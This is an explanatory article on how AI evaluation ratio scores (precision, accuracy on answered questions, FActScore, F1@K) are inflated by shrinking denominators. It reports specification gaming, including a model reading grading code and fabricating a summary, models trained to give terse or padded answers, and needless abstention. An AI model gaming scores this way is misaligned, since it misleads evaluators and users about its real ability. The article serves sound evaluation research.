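# Gaming ratio metrics through small or empty denominators in AI evaluation

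## Ratio scores and the counts beneath them

A ratio metric divides one count, the numerator, by another, the denominator. Many headline scores for AI systems are ratios, such as the share of exam questions that a language model answers correctly, or the share of programming jobs completed by an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools). The numerator is usually the number of successes, and the denominator is the total they are a share of.

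A ratio score rises when the system succeeds more often, but it also rises when its denominator shrinks proportionally faster than its numerator. In many evaluations, the system under test or the people running the test can shrink the denominator, so a system can get an excellent score while doing very little. If the system does nothing at all, the denominator may be zero, which leaves the score undefined until someone chooses a value for it.

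### Three bug-finders

In a hypothetical test, three automated systems review the same 1,000 software changes and are supposed to flag the 100 that are faulty. System A flags 120 changes and is right about 84 of them. System B flags one change and is right. System C flags nothing.

Precision is the share of a system's positive predictions (here, its flags) that are correct. Recall is the share of actual positives (here, the faulty changes) that the system finds. If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of faulty changes the system missed, then precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

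| System | Flags | Correct flags | Missed faults | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 84 | 16 | 84/120 = 70% | 84/100 = 84% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/100 = 1% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0/0, undefined | 0/100 = 0% |

On precision alone, B beats A by 30 points, but it leaves 99 faults in the software. Recall ranks the systems more sensibly because its denominator is the 100 faults that the test's builders set before any system ran. Precision's denominator is the number of flags, which depends on the system being tested.

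*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on worked scenarios, lists the conditions under which each common metric fails. Recall is undefined only if the test set contains no positive cases, which a competent test builder can prevent. Precision is undefined whenever the classifier makes no positive predictions, and any system can do this on any test set.

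Real code-review tools show a milder version of the same split. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran several tools on 200 pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, wrote 266 comments, of which 74 matched the experts', for a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 5,980 and matched 435, for a precision of about 7% and a recall of 29%. Codex therefore scored almost four times higher on precision, and Claude Code almost six times higher on recall. Both recall figures have the same denominator, the 1,505 verified comments, while the denominators for precision differ by a factor of more than twenty. Nothing here suggests gaming, and Li and colleagues suspect that Codex's review loop stops early on most pull requests. Their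 ranking warrants some caution because they built the winning tool, but they published the counts, so anyone can recalculate the ratios.

A benchmark can use a fixed denominator. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, assembled 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, each containing a bug that human developers had confirmed. Their score is the share of tasks in which the agent names the bug among its top five comments, and the best agent reached 71.9%. An agent that made no comments on 400 of the tasks could not score above 60%. The drawback is that the score does not penalize false alarms within the five-comment limit, so an agent loses no points by padding every review.

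A fixed denominator doesn't make a score sound on its own either. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 changes that a system classifies correctly, so no system can shrink its denominator. System C still gets 90% by flagging nothing, because 900 of the changes are fine. Baygin and colleagues work through a more extreme case, with 1% positives, in which a rule that never predicts a positive has an accuracy of 0.990. Scoring a system that never flags anything is a quick test for any metric, and accuracy fails it when the test set is lopsided.

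### Who controls the denominator

In question answering, the usual way to shrink a denominator is abstention: declining to answer, or to make a prediction, on an item. Coverage is the share of all items on which the system does commit to an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With C correct answers and E errors on N questions, coverage is (C + E)/N and risk, the error rate among the answers given, is E/(C + E). Turn risk around and the result is accuracy on answered questions, C/(C + E). Overall accuracy is C/N. The two accuracies share a numerator, and coverage connects them:

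overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on answered questions.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how much a model's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy on the questions it answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of that period, got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, and did not attempt the other 75.3%. Its overall accuracy was therefore 5.1%, but its accuracy on answered questions, which SimpleQA labels "correct given attempted", was 20.6%, because the same number of correct answers is divided by about a quarter as many questions (0.247 × 0.206 ≈ 0.051). Both figures are valid, but someone who sees only one of them cannot work out the other without the coverage, which is the share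 of questions attempted.

Abstention also affects precision and recall unequally. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a classifier that either names the hacking group behind a piece of malware or abstains. Its precision excludes the abstentions, while its recall counts each one as a miss.

When the system being evaluated is an agent, the people running the evaluation also influence the denominator, because they decide which attempts count. An attempt is one run of a system on one task, started under the evaluation's rules. It can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a model provider's outage or a crash of the test machine. In one analysis of agent failures on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filters out infrastructure errors but keeps the trials in which the agent ran out of time. That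 choice is defensible, but it removes roughly 27% of all trials.

The system's behaviour and the evaluator's choice can also combine. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of agent runs exhausted their budget and produced no score. An average over the completed runs leaves those out, so an agent that exhausts its budget on tasks it cannot do would look better than one that finishes and fails. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, avoids most of this problem by replacing runs interrupted by the infrastructure and scoring timeouts and memory exhaustion as the agent's failures. Its main panel has 768 scored runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, selected by a rule that does not use their scores.

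People who run experiments on websites met this problem earlier. Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, discuss the "stable denominator assumption", which holds when the change being tested cannot affect the denominator. When the assumption fails, a rise or fall in the ratio is hard to interpret. Revenue per user can rise because revenue grew, or because a bad change drove away the less active users and left the big spenders. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) points out that if video plays rise by more than likes do, likes per play falls although both counts improved. In such cases, Jin and Ba advise studying the numerator and the denominator separately before drawing conclusions, and this advice applies unchanged to AI evaluation.

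### Gaming without a cheat

Here, gaming means raising a score without improving what the score should measure, regardless of motive. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) similarly defines specification gaming, a wider notion, as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. That definition doesn't depend on the model's intent either.

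Targets invite this kind of gaming because the easiest way to raise a number is often not the one the target's author had in mind, and flagging fewer changes is much easier than finding more bugs. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, add that training a neural network turns a measure into a target by definition, so the pressure exists even where nobody set out to exploit the measure.

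A developer could produce System B without trying to game the metric. A bug detector typically gives each change a suspicion score and flags everything above some threshold. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best precision may well choose one so high that only the most suspicious change exceeds it. Metrics that look more balanced than precision do not always prevent this. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that as the events to detect become very rare, choosing the threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of agreement between predicted and actual labels) leads towards a rule that never raises an alarm, even when the underlying model separates the cases well. This is a mathematical argument about a limit, and it does not measure how often developers end up with such a rule.

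A training process can do the same without a developer choosing anything. If false alarms reduce reward and missed bugs do not, training favours fewer flags. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. That case involved no ratio, but it shows the same drift towards inaction. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, also seems to make specification gaming in general more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found relative increases of 32% to 170%.

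An evaluator can also inflate a success rate in good faith by dropping runs that should count. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 50, fails on 30 and crashes on 20 because it used too much memory. Its success rate is 50%. An evaluator who mistakes the crashes for machine trouble and drops them will publish 50/80, or 62.5%. This is why *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for embodied tasks, requires researchers to fix the exclusion rules and the main denominator before they see any results.

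Useful caution can produce the same numbers as gaming. A system that declines what it cannot do, and says so, is often the better system. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the field's basic trade-off, in which more selective systems can make fewer errors but answer fewer queries. Caution differs from gaming in whether the person relying on the system learns what it left undone. System B's precision is 1/1 whether or not it reports that it could assess only one change and that a human should check the other 999. If it does report this, its user loses little beyond time. If it doesn't, and those 999 go out to customers as though B had cleared them, 99 faults go with them.

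Penalizing every abstention doesn't solve the problem either, because it can reward made-up answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of data-entry tasks in which one instruction file was empty, and told them that the grader would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. An honest system would report the empty file. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that an article was missing, read the grading code, and made up a summary of the article. The score given to a non-answer therefore matters, but common metrics leave it implicit. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate counts it as a right one. The paper instead keeps coverage and risk separate.

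### Three separate problems

A denominator may leave out the hard items. Suppose System A raises 80 flags on small changes, 72 of them correct, and 40 on sprawling changes, 12 of them correct. If its developer switches it off for the sprawling changes, precision rises from 84/120 = 70% to 72/80 = 90%. The system is no better at finding problems, and its recall drops from 84% to 72%. The split is invented, but the pattern is plausible because Yang and colleagues found that review agents do worse on larger and more mixed changes.

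A ratio with a small denominator may be too uncertain to be useful. Baygin and colleagues compare 38 correct out of 40 with 3,800 out of 4,000. Both are 95%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's formula, which assumes independent cases) runs from 83.5% to 98.6% for the smaller sample and from 94.3% to 95.6% for the larger. By the same formula, the interval for System B's precision, based on one correct flag, runs from about 21% to 100%. System A's runs from about 61% to 77%, entirely inside B's. B's 30-point lead in precision is therefore compatible with B being the less precise system.

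The denominator may also be zero, as for System C. The ratio is then 0/0, which has no value, so more decimal places or a wider interval cannot help. A person or a software default must have supplied any number that appears in the results table.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A rule requiring at least 50 flags would disqualify B and C but not the trimmed version of A, which has 80. A convention for 0/0 covers C but not B, which avoids the rule by flagging one change.

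## Precision when a system predicts almost nothing

System B reached a precision of 100% by flagging one change in a thousand. Raising the confidence threshold can move many systems closer to 100% precision, even though they have learned nothing new.

### Why fewer predictions raise precision

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right: of all the items to which it gives a 90% chance, about 90% turn out to be positive. For a calibrated system that keeps only the items with a confidence p at or above some threshold t,

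expected precision at t = the mean of p over the items kept.

Raising the threshold t removes the items with the lowest p, so the mean p of the remaining items rises. If no items lie between the old and new thresholds, the mean stays the same. Once no items remain, the mean is undefined.

Suppose System A's 120 flags have calibrated scores: 10 at 95%, 40 at 90% and 70 at 55%. The expected number of correct flags is 9.5 + 36 + 38.5 = 84, which matches the result in the earlier example. System A's developer can choose among three thresholds.

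| Threshold | Flags kept | Expected correct flags | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 45.5 | 91% | 45.5% |
| 55% | 120 | 84 | 70% | 84% |

An extra flag raises expected precision only if its chance of being right is higher than the precision so far. With 50 flags and a precision of 91%, flagging a change that is 55% likely to be faulty lowers expected precision, although most engineers would want to know about the change. The 70 flags of this kind cover 38 or 39 of the 100 faults in the test.

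Short lists are also more likely to score perfectly by luck. If errors are independent, the ten flags that each have a 95% chance of being correct will all be correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that all of the top 50 flags are correct is below 1%. Searching for the best threshold on one test set will therefore often produce a perfect score, usually from a very short list.

A badly calibrated system can still gain precision by flagging less, as long as it ranks its flags correctly. Suppose the three groups are actually correct 80%, 70% and 40% of the time. Precision is then 80% at 10 flags, 72% at 50 and 53% at 120, which is lower than the system's confidence implied but still rises as the list shrinks. If the ranking is wrong, precision can fall as the list shrinks. For example, if System A gives too much confidence to flags in automatically generated files, and only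 half of its ten most confident flags are correct, precision is 50% at 10 flags, 82% at 50 and 66% at 120. The strictest threshold then gives the lowest precision. A developer looking for the highest precision would stop at 50 flags, where the system would find only 41 of the 100 faults.

### BLEU's brevity penalty

This problem arose early in machine translation. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a metric that compares a machine's translation with human reference translations by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference. This share is a precision because its denominator is the number of n-grams the machine produced, so a translation that stops after a few safe words can score 100%. Ordinary recall is awkward here because a sentence has many correct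 translations that use different words, so BLEU uses length as a substitute.

With p₁ to p₄ for the four precisions, c for the length of the machine's translation in words and r for the length of the reference, the formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

BP is the brevity penalty. If the ten-word reference is "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday after long debate" and a machine outputs only "The committee approved the budget", all five words match, as do all four adjacent pairs, all three triples and both four-word sequences, so every precision is 100%. The penalty, and therefore the score, is e^(1 − 10/5) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

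A second machine translates the whole sentence but writes "Monday" for "Tuesday". Every n-gram containing the wrong word fails to match the reference, which leaves precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7 and a geometric mean of about 0.66. The translation is as long as the reference, so the penalty doesn't lower its score. The half-sentence would score higher without the penalty, at 1.00 to 0.66, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.37, so the full translation ranks first.

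BLEU also counts a repeated word at most as many times as a reference contains it, so "the the the the" does not score 100% on single words. The length comparison normally covers a whole test set rather than each sentence, so a system can drop half of one sentence and make up the length with extra words in others.

### Counting the true claims in a long answer

The same problem arises in scoring chatbot answers when there is no reference text to supply a length. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its factual precision, the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts in the answer. A model's FActScore is the mean score over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals.

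When checked by humans, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the start. Cutting each biography off halfway would probably have raised the scores without any change to the models. Stopping early acts like a confidence threshold, with a fact's position serving as a rough measure of confidence.

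Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could score higher by writing fewer facts or refusing more often, so they recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their automated comparison of twelve models, the 13-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna had very similar factual precision, even though Vicuna wrote about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca about 17. Precision also doesn't measure which facts are missing. One sample biography of Mary I of England was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

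The FActScore software added a penalty for short answers. Its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, says the penalty applies to answers with fewer facts than a setting called gamma, which is 10 by default. The code uses BLEU's formula with facts in place of words, so it multiplies the precision of an answer with n facts by e^(1 − 10/n) when n is below 10. An answer with five facts, all true, then scores 0.37 instead of 1, and an answer with a single true fact scores almost 0. The package's page on PyPI, the main Python software index, lists one output with the penalty and one without, so two published FActScores may not be comparable. The penalty also doesn't apply to answers with ten or more facts. ChatGPT averaged about 35 facts per biography in the human study, so it could have dropped its 25 least certain ones without being penalized.

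LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for long answers, introduced a score with an adjustable target. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, define it as follows, for an answer with T claims of which S are supported:

precision P = S/T

recall at K: R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

K is the number of true claims that a full answer should contain. With K = 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, so its F1@20 is about 0.10. An answer with 20 claims, 14 of them true, has a precision and recall of 0.7, so its F1@20 is 0.70.

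Amatya and colleagues also provide a real example of System B. They retrained one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods for improving factuality and compared the results on the same prompts. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography, 0.4 of them supported. Its F1@20 was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model. Nobody had set out to game the score; the method's training data consisted of short answers to quiz-style questions, and after the first training stage the average biography fell from 274 words to 3.

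F1@K depends heavily on K, which has no obvious right value. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims across the models they are comparing, so a model's score depends on how much the other models write. Amatya and colleagues rescored identical biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models. The untrained model scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The lowest K came from a group that included five variants of the terse FAITH model, and FAITH's score rose to 0.16 at that K. A developer can thus lower K for all of the models by entering several that write very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) rejected K as semi-arbitrary and reported the number of supported claims alongside precision.

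### Training on factual precision

Reinforcement learning optimizes a metric far more persistently than a developer adjusting a threshold, so it tests the metric harder. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used factual precision as a reward. They report that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers, since it is far easier to produce one correct fact than fifty without an error.

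Their main experiment used the same Llama model in two stages. In the first stage, they had it write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision over six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so the choice of precise examples may not account for the whole drop in supported claims.

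Reinforcement learning on another 4,000 or so prompts followed. For each answer, software extracted the claims and checked them against web search results. With F supported claims out of T, the full reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, and the third is meant to reward relevance. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the corresponding term. In the results, "win rate" is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

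| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01), relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
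| Precision, detail (λ = 0.1), relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The "precision only" row does not show the expected collapse. Supported claims rose to 30.0, above both the original model and the model after its first stage. The 1 in the denominator is probably part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes short answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, one with ten scores 10/11 and one with fifty scores 50/51. An answer with 14 true claims out of 20 scores 14/21, or 0.67, so it beats the single true claim, which would win on plain precision. Amatya and colleagues show algebraically that at any fixed precision above zero, the term grows with the number of claims. The row therefore tests precision with a mild bonus for length, and it cannot show what plain precision would have done.

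Adding the detail term without the relevance term made the answers less useful. It raised precision by another 4.8 points and the number of supported claims by 8.3, but the judge preferred the original model's answers nearly two times out of three. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. With the relevance term in place, adding the small detail term raised the number of supported claims by 3.8 and lowered precision by one point, and the win rate stayed above 50%. When the detail term was ten times larger, the win rate fell below 50% again.

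Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains in a much smaller attempt, which used about a tenth of the training steps and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They limit this result to the shorter training run and draw no conclusion about the method with the full number of training steps.

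The clearest evidence of shortening comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who in *From Refuse to Richness* gave an answer 1 point if it had no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. This reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does, though it is not a ratio. If each sentence has an independent 97% chance of being supported, an 8-sentence answer earns the point 78% of the time and a 16-sentence answer 61% of the time, although both have an expected precision of 97%. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for very short ones.

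They then used two small open models to compare this reward with versions that included other terms. To measure completeness, they wrote a checklist of key points for each question, and required points made up most of the score.

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Key-point score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
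| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support, key points, relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, key points, relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

When rewarded only for support, the DeepSeek model more than doubled its share of clean answers, but its number of factual sentences and its key-point score both fell by more than half. Judged by the first column alone, this would be the best of the eight results.

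The detail term, which Wang and colleagues adapted from Chen and colleagues' reward, helped Qwen3-4B write more but hardly changed the DeepSeek model. Its weight may have been too low. At λ = 0.1, going from 8 supported sentences to 16 adds about 0.06 to the reward, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point. Doubling the length therefore raises the expected reward only if it reduces the chance of an answer with no unsupported sentences by less than about 6 percentage points. In the 97% example, the chance falls by 17 points. But Qwen3-4B had the same reward weights and still wrote more, so the low weight is at most part of the explanation.

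Rewarding the key points improved completeness more on both models, but left fewer answers free of unsupported sentences. A checklist written before training is a fixed denominator, like the 100 faults in the bug-finding test. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly rewards both the truth of the claims made and the share of a prepared list of facts that the answer includes. The check on support is still needed alongside the checklist. When Wang and colleagues rewarded key points alone, the two models reached their highest key-point scores, 0.546 and 0.528, but only 9.7% and 14.9% of their answers were free of unsupported sentences.

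A target number of claims can also keep answers from shrinking. FactAlign, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, trains on F1@K with K = 100. In their test, the released FactAlign model made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45.2 against 46.0), and precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. When they retrained a smaller model with the method, without part of the original data, F1@100 got worse. The good result therefore comes from one released model and may not hold for every model trained on F1@K.

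Researchers now treat the tendency to shorten answers as a known problem. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that precision-only metrics and rewards favour short, less detailed answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes among its baselines a reward with terms for detail and relevance, which it says are there to prevent overly short responses.

### Padding with trivial claims

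The rule that discourages doubtful claims also rewards trivial ones. Adding a claim raises the expected precision if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision, as it nearly always is for an obvious truth. An answer with 6 true claims out of 10 has a precision of 60%. Adding ten true statements that tell the reader nothing new raises it to 16 out of 20, or 80%.

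In an extreme example from *Core* (2024), a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden repeats "Biden is a human." ten times and gets perfect factual precision. The paper distinguishes two tricks, stating trivial facts and repeating likely ones, and proposes counting only claims that are both informative and distinct. BLEU handled repetition in translation by capping the credit for repeated words, but a factuality score needs a way to recognize paraphrases.

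FActScore's human version had some protection against padding with irrelevant facts. Its annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the published shares imply that these facts stayed in the denominator without adding to the numerator. ChatGPT's 58.3% is its supported share, 50.0%, divided by the share of everything except refusals, 85.8%. Excluding irrelevant facts from the denominator would have given 64.5%. The automated version, which made the metric cheap enough for wide use, only checks whether each fact has support, so a true but irrelevant fact counts as a success.

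Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by scoring long answers with VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, and then removing the claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt. For the methods that wrote long answers, precision dropped by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests. The untrained model's precision on those requests fell from 61.8% to 49.1%, so much of the padding was there before any factuality training. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method went from slightly ahead of the untrained model, at 62.4%, to slightly behind it, at 47.1%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

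Some answers were almost entirely padding. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with the precision reward but without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him. It then said that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named a few famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision. Restoring the relevance term at a weight of 0.1 made no measurable difference in a short training run.

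The measured drops probably overstate the padding. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels matched, they agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed. Because almost half of the removed claims in that sample were relevant, Amatya and colleagues call the drops an upper bound.

Dropping precision from the reward causes a different kind of padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models rewarded only for covering the points on a checklist. The models' answers became more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or false material. On a set of medical questions, they beat the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When Ryu and colleagues added a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, checklist coverage stayed about the same, answers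 got shorter, and the win rate rose to 68.0%.

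## Accuracy on answered questions when a system abstains

A model can omit doubtful claims from a long answer one at a time, but the answer to a short factual question contains only one claim, so omitting it means not answering the question.

SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues define a correct response as one that contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A response is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. In their example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, but naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. "I don't know" and advice to look it up online count as not attempted.

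Overall accuracy includes unattempted questions in its denominator, while accuracy on answered questions excludes them. Abstaining on a question the system would have gotten wrong therefore raises its accuracy on answered questions and leaves its overall accuracy unchanged. If the system abstains on a question it would have gotten right, its overall accuracy falls, but a system that makes no errors keeps 100% accuracy on answered questions as long as it answers at least one.

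Suppose four hypothetical systems face the same 1,000 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on answered questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 510 | 90 | 400 | 85% | 51% |
| Near-silent | 10 | 0 | 990 | 100% | 1% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | 0% |

The two accuracies rank the first three systems in opposite orders. If Careful is the same model as Full with an instruction to skip doubtful questions, skipping 400 questions avoids 310 errors and loses 90 right answers, which many users would accept. If Near-silent is also that model, it loses another 500 right answers to avoid the last 90 errors. Its perfect score is also weak evidence, because by Wilson's formula 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%, while Careful's interval runs from about 82% to 88%.

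Abstaining at random would not raise a system's expected accuracy on the questions it answers. If Full skipped 400 questions at random, its expected score would be 360 right answers out of 600, which is still 60%. Careful's 85% therefore shows that it can distinguish, to some extent, the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. The 85% doesn't measure how many of the skipped questions Careful could have answered correctly.

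### SimpleQA's results in 2024

The models that Wei and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but their results show how much abstention can change a ranking.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
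| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% |

(The original table gives 38.0% for GPT-4o in the last column. That must be a slip, because accuracy on answered questions cannot be lower than overall accuracy. The other columns give 38.6%.)

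GPT-4o-mini answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku had higher accuracy on the questions it answered (20.6% versus 8.7%) because it skipped three quarters of the test.

Haiku's caution was probably worthwhile. Over 4,326 questions, GPT-4o-mini gave about 150 more right answers than Haiku and about 3,070 more wrong ones, or about 20 extra errors for each extra right answer. Few people would accept that unless they could easily check every answer. Haiku's accuracy on the questions it answered was more than twice as high, but nothing in the table shows that it knew more. If Haiku had guessed on the questions it skipped and got 5% of them right, its overall accuracy would have been 8.9%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's. Two models with equal knowledge can therefore differ by 12 points on this measure.

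Comparisons between the companies need caution because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. This may have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's, which could affect their accuracy, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini attempted 99% of the questions and Haiku 25%.

### Needless abstention in RevisitQA

SimpleQA cannot show whether an abstention was needless, because nobody knows what the model would have answered. *RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this for some models. Zhong and colleagues put 2,577 multiple-choice questions about short videos to 22 models. Every question has three answers and a fourth option stating that the video so far does not settle the matter. The fourth option is correct for 26% of the questions. They then gave five of the models the same questions without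 the fourth option, which forced them to choose an answer.

| Model | Coverage | Error rate on answered questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Answerable questions right | Same, when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.9% | 44.0% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.7% | 61.4% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 89.0% | 47.5% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
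| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.1% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.4% | 49.5% | 1.5% | 66.0% | 66.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest error rate on answered questions and the fewest right answers. Its error rate was 3.5 points lower than MiniCPM's, but MiniCPM answered twice as many of the answerable questions correctly. Many of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstentions were needless. It abstained on 36.9% of the answerable questions that it got right when forced to choose. It abstained more often on the answerable questions that it got wrong when forced to choose (60.0%) and on the unanswerable ones (80.0%), so its abstentions were not random, but they only crudely separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

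Low coverage does not guarantee a good ratio. Qwen2.5-VL-3B skipped more than a third of the questions and still had the highest error rate of the five models.

Some of the needless abstentions may be due to disputable labels. Two people who checked a sample of 141 questions agreed with the benchmark's answers about 84% of the time. Disagreement at that rate is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's normal and forced accuracy.

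### Does the ratio measure trustworthiness?

One argument for accuracy on answered questions is that trust concerns the answers a system gives, so a system that rarely answers but is nearly always right deserves more trust than one that answers everything and is often wrong. This assumes that users see only the answers, that abstaining does little harm, and that the answered questions resemble the ones users need.

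**Users see only the answers.** Someone who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. Accuracy on answered questions estimates this probability, and overall accuracy does not. An answer from Careful is more likely to be right than one from Full, although Careful's overall accuracy is nine points lower. The assumption that users see only the answers fits a search page that shows an AI-written answer when there is one and ordinary links otherwise.

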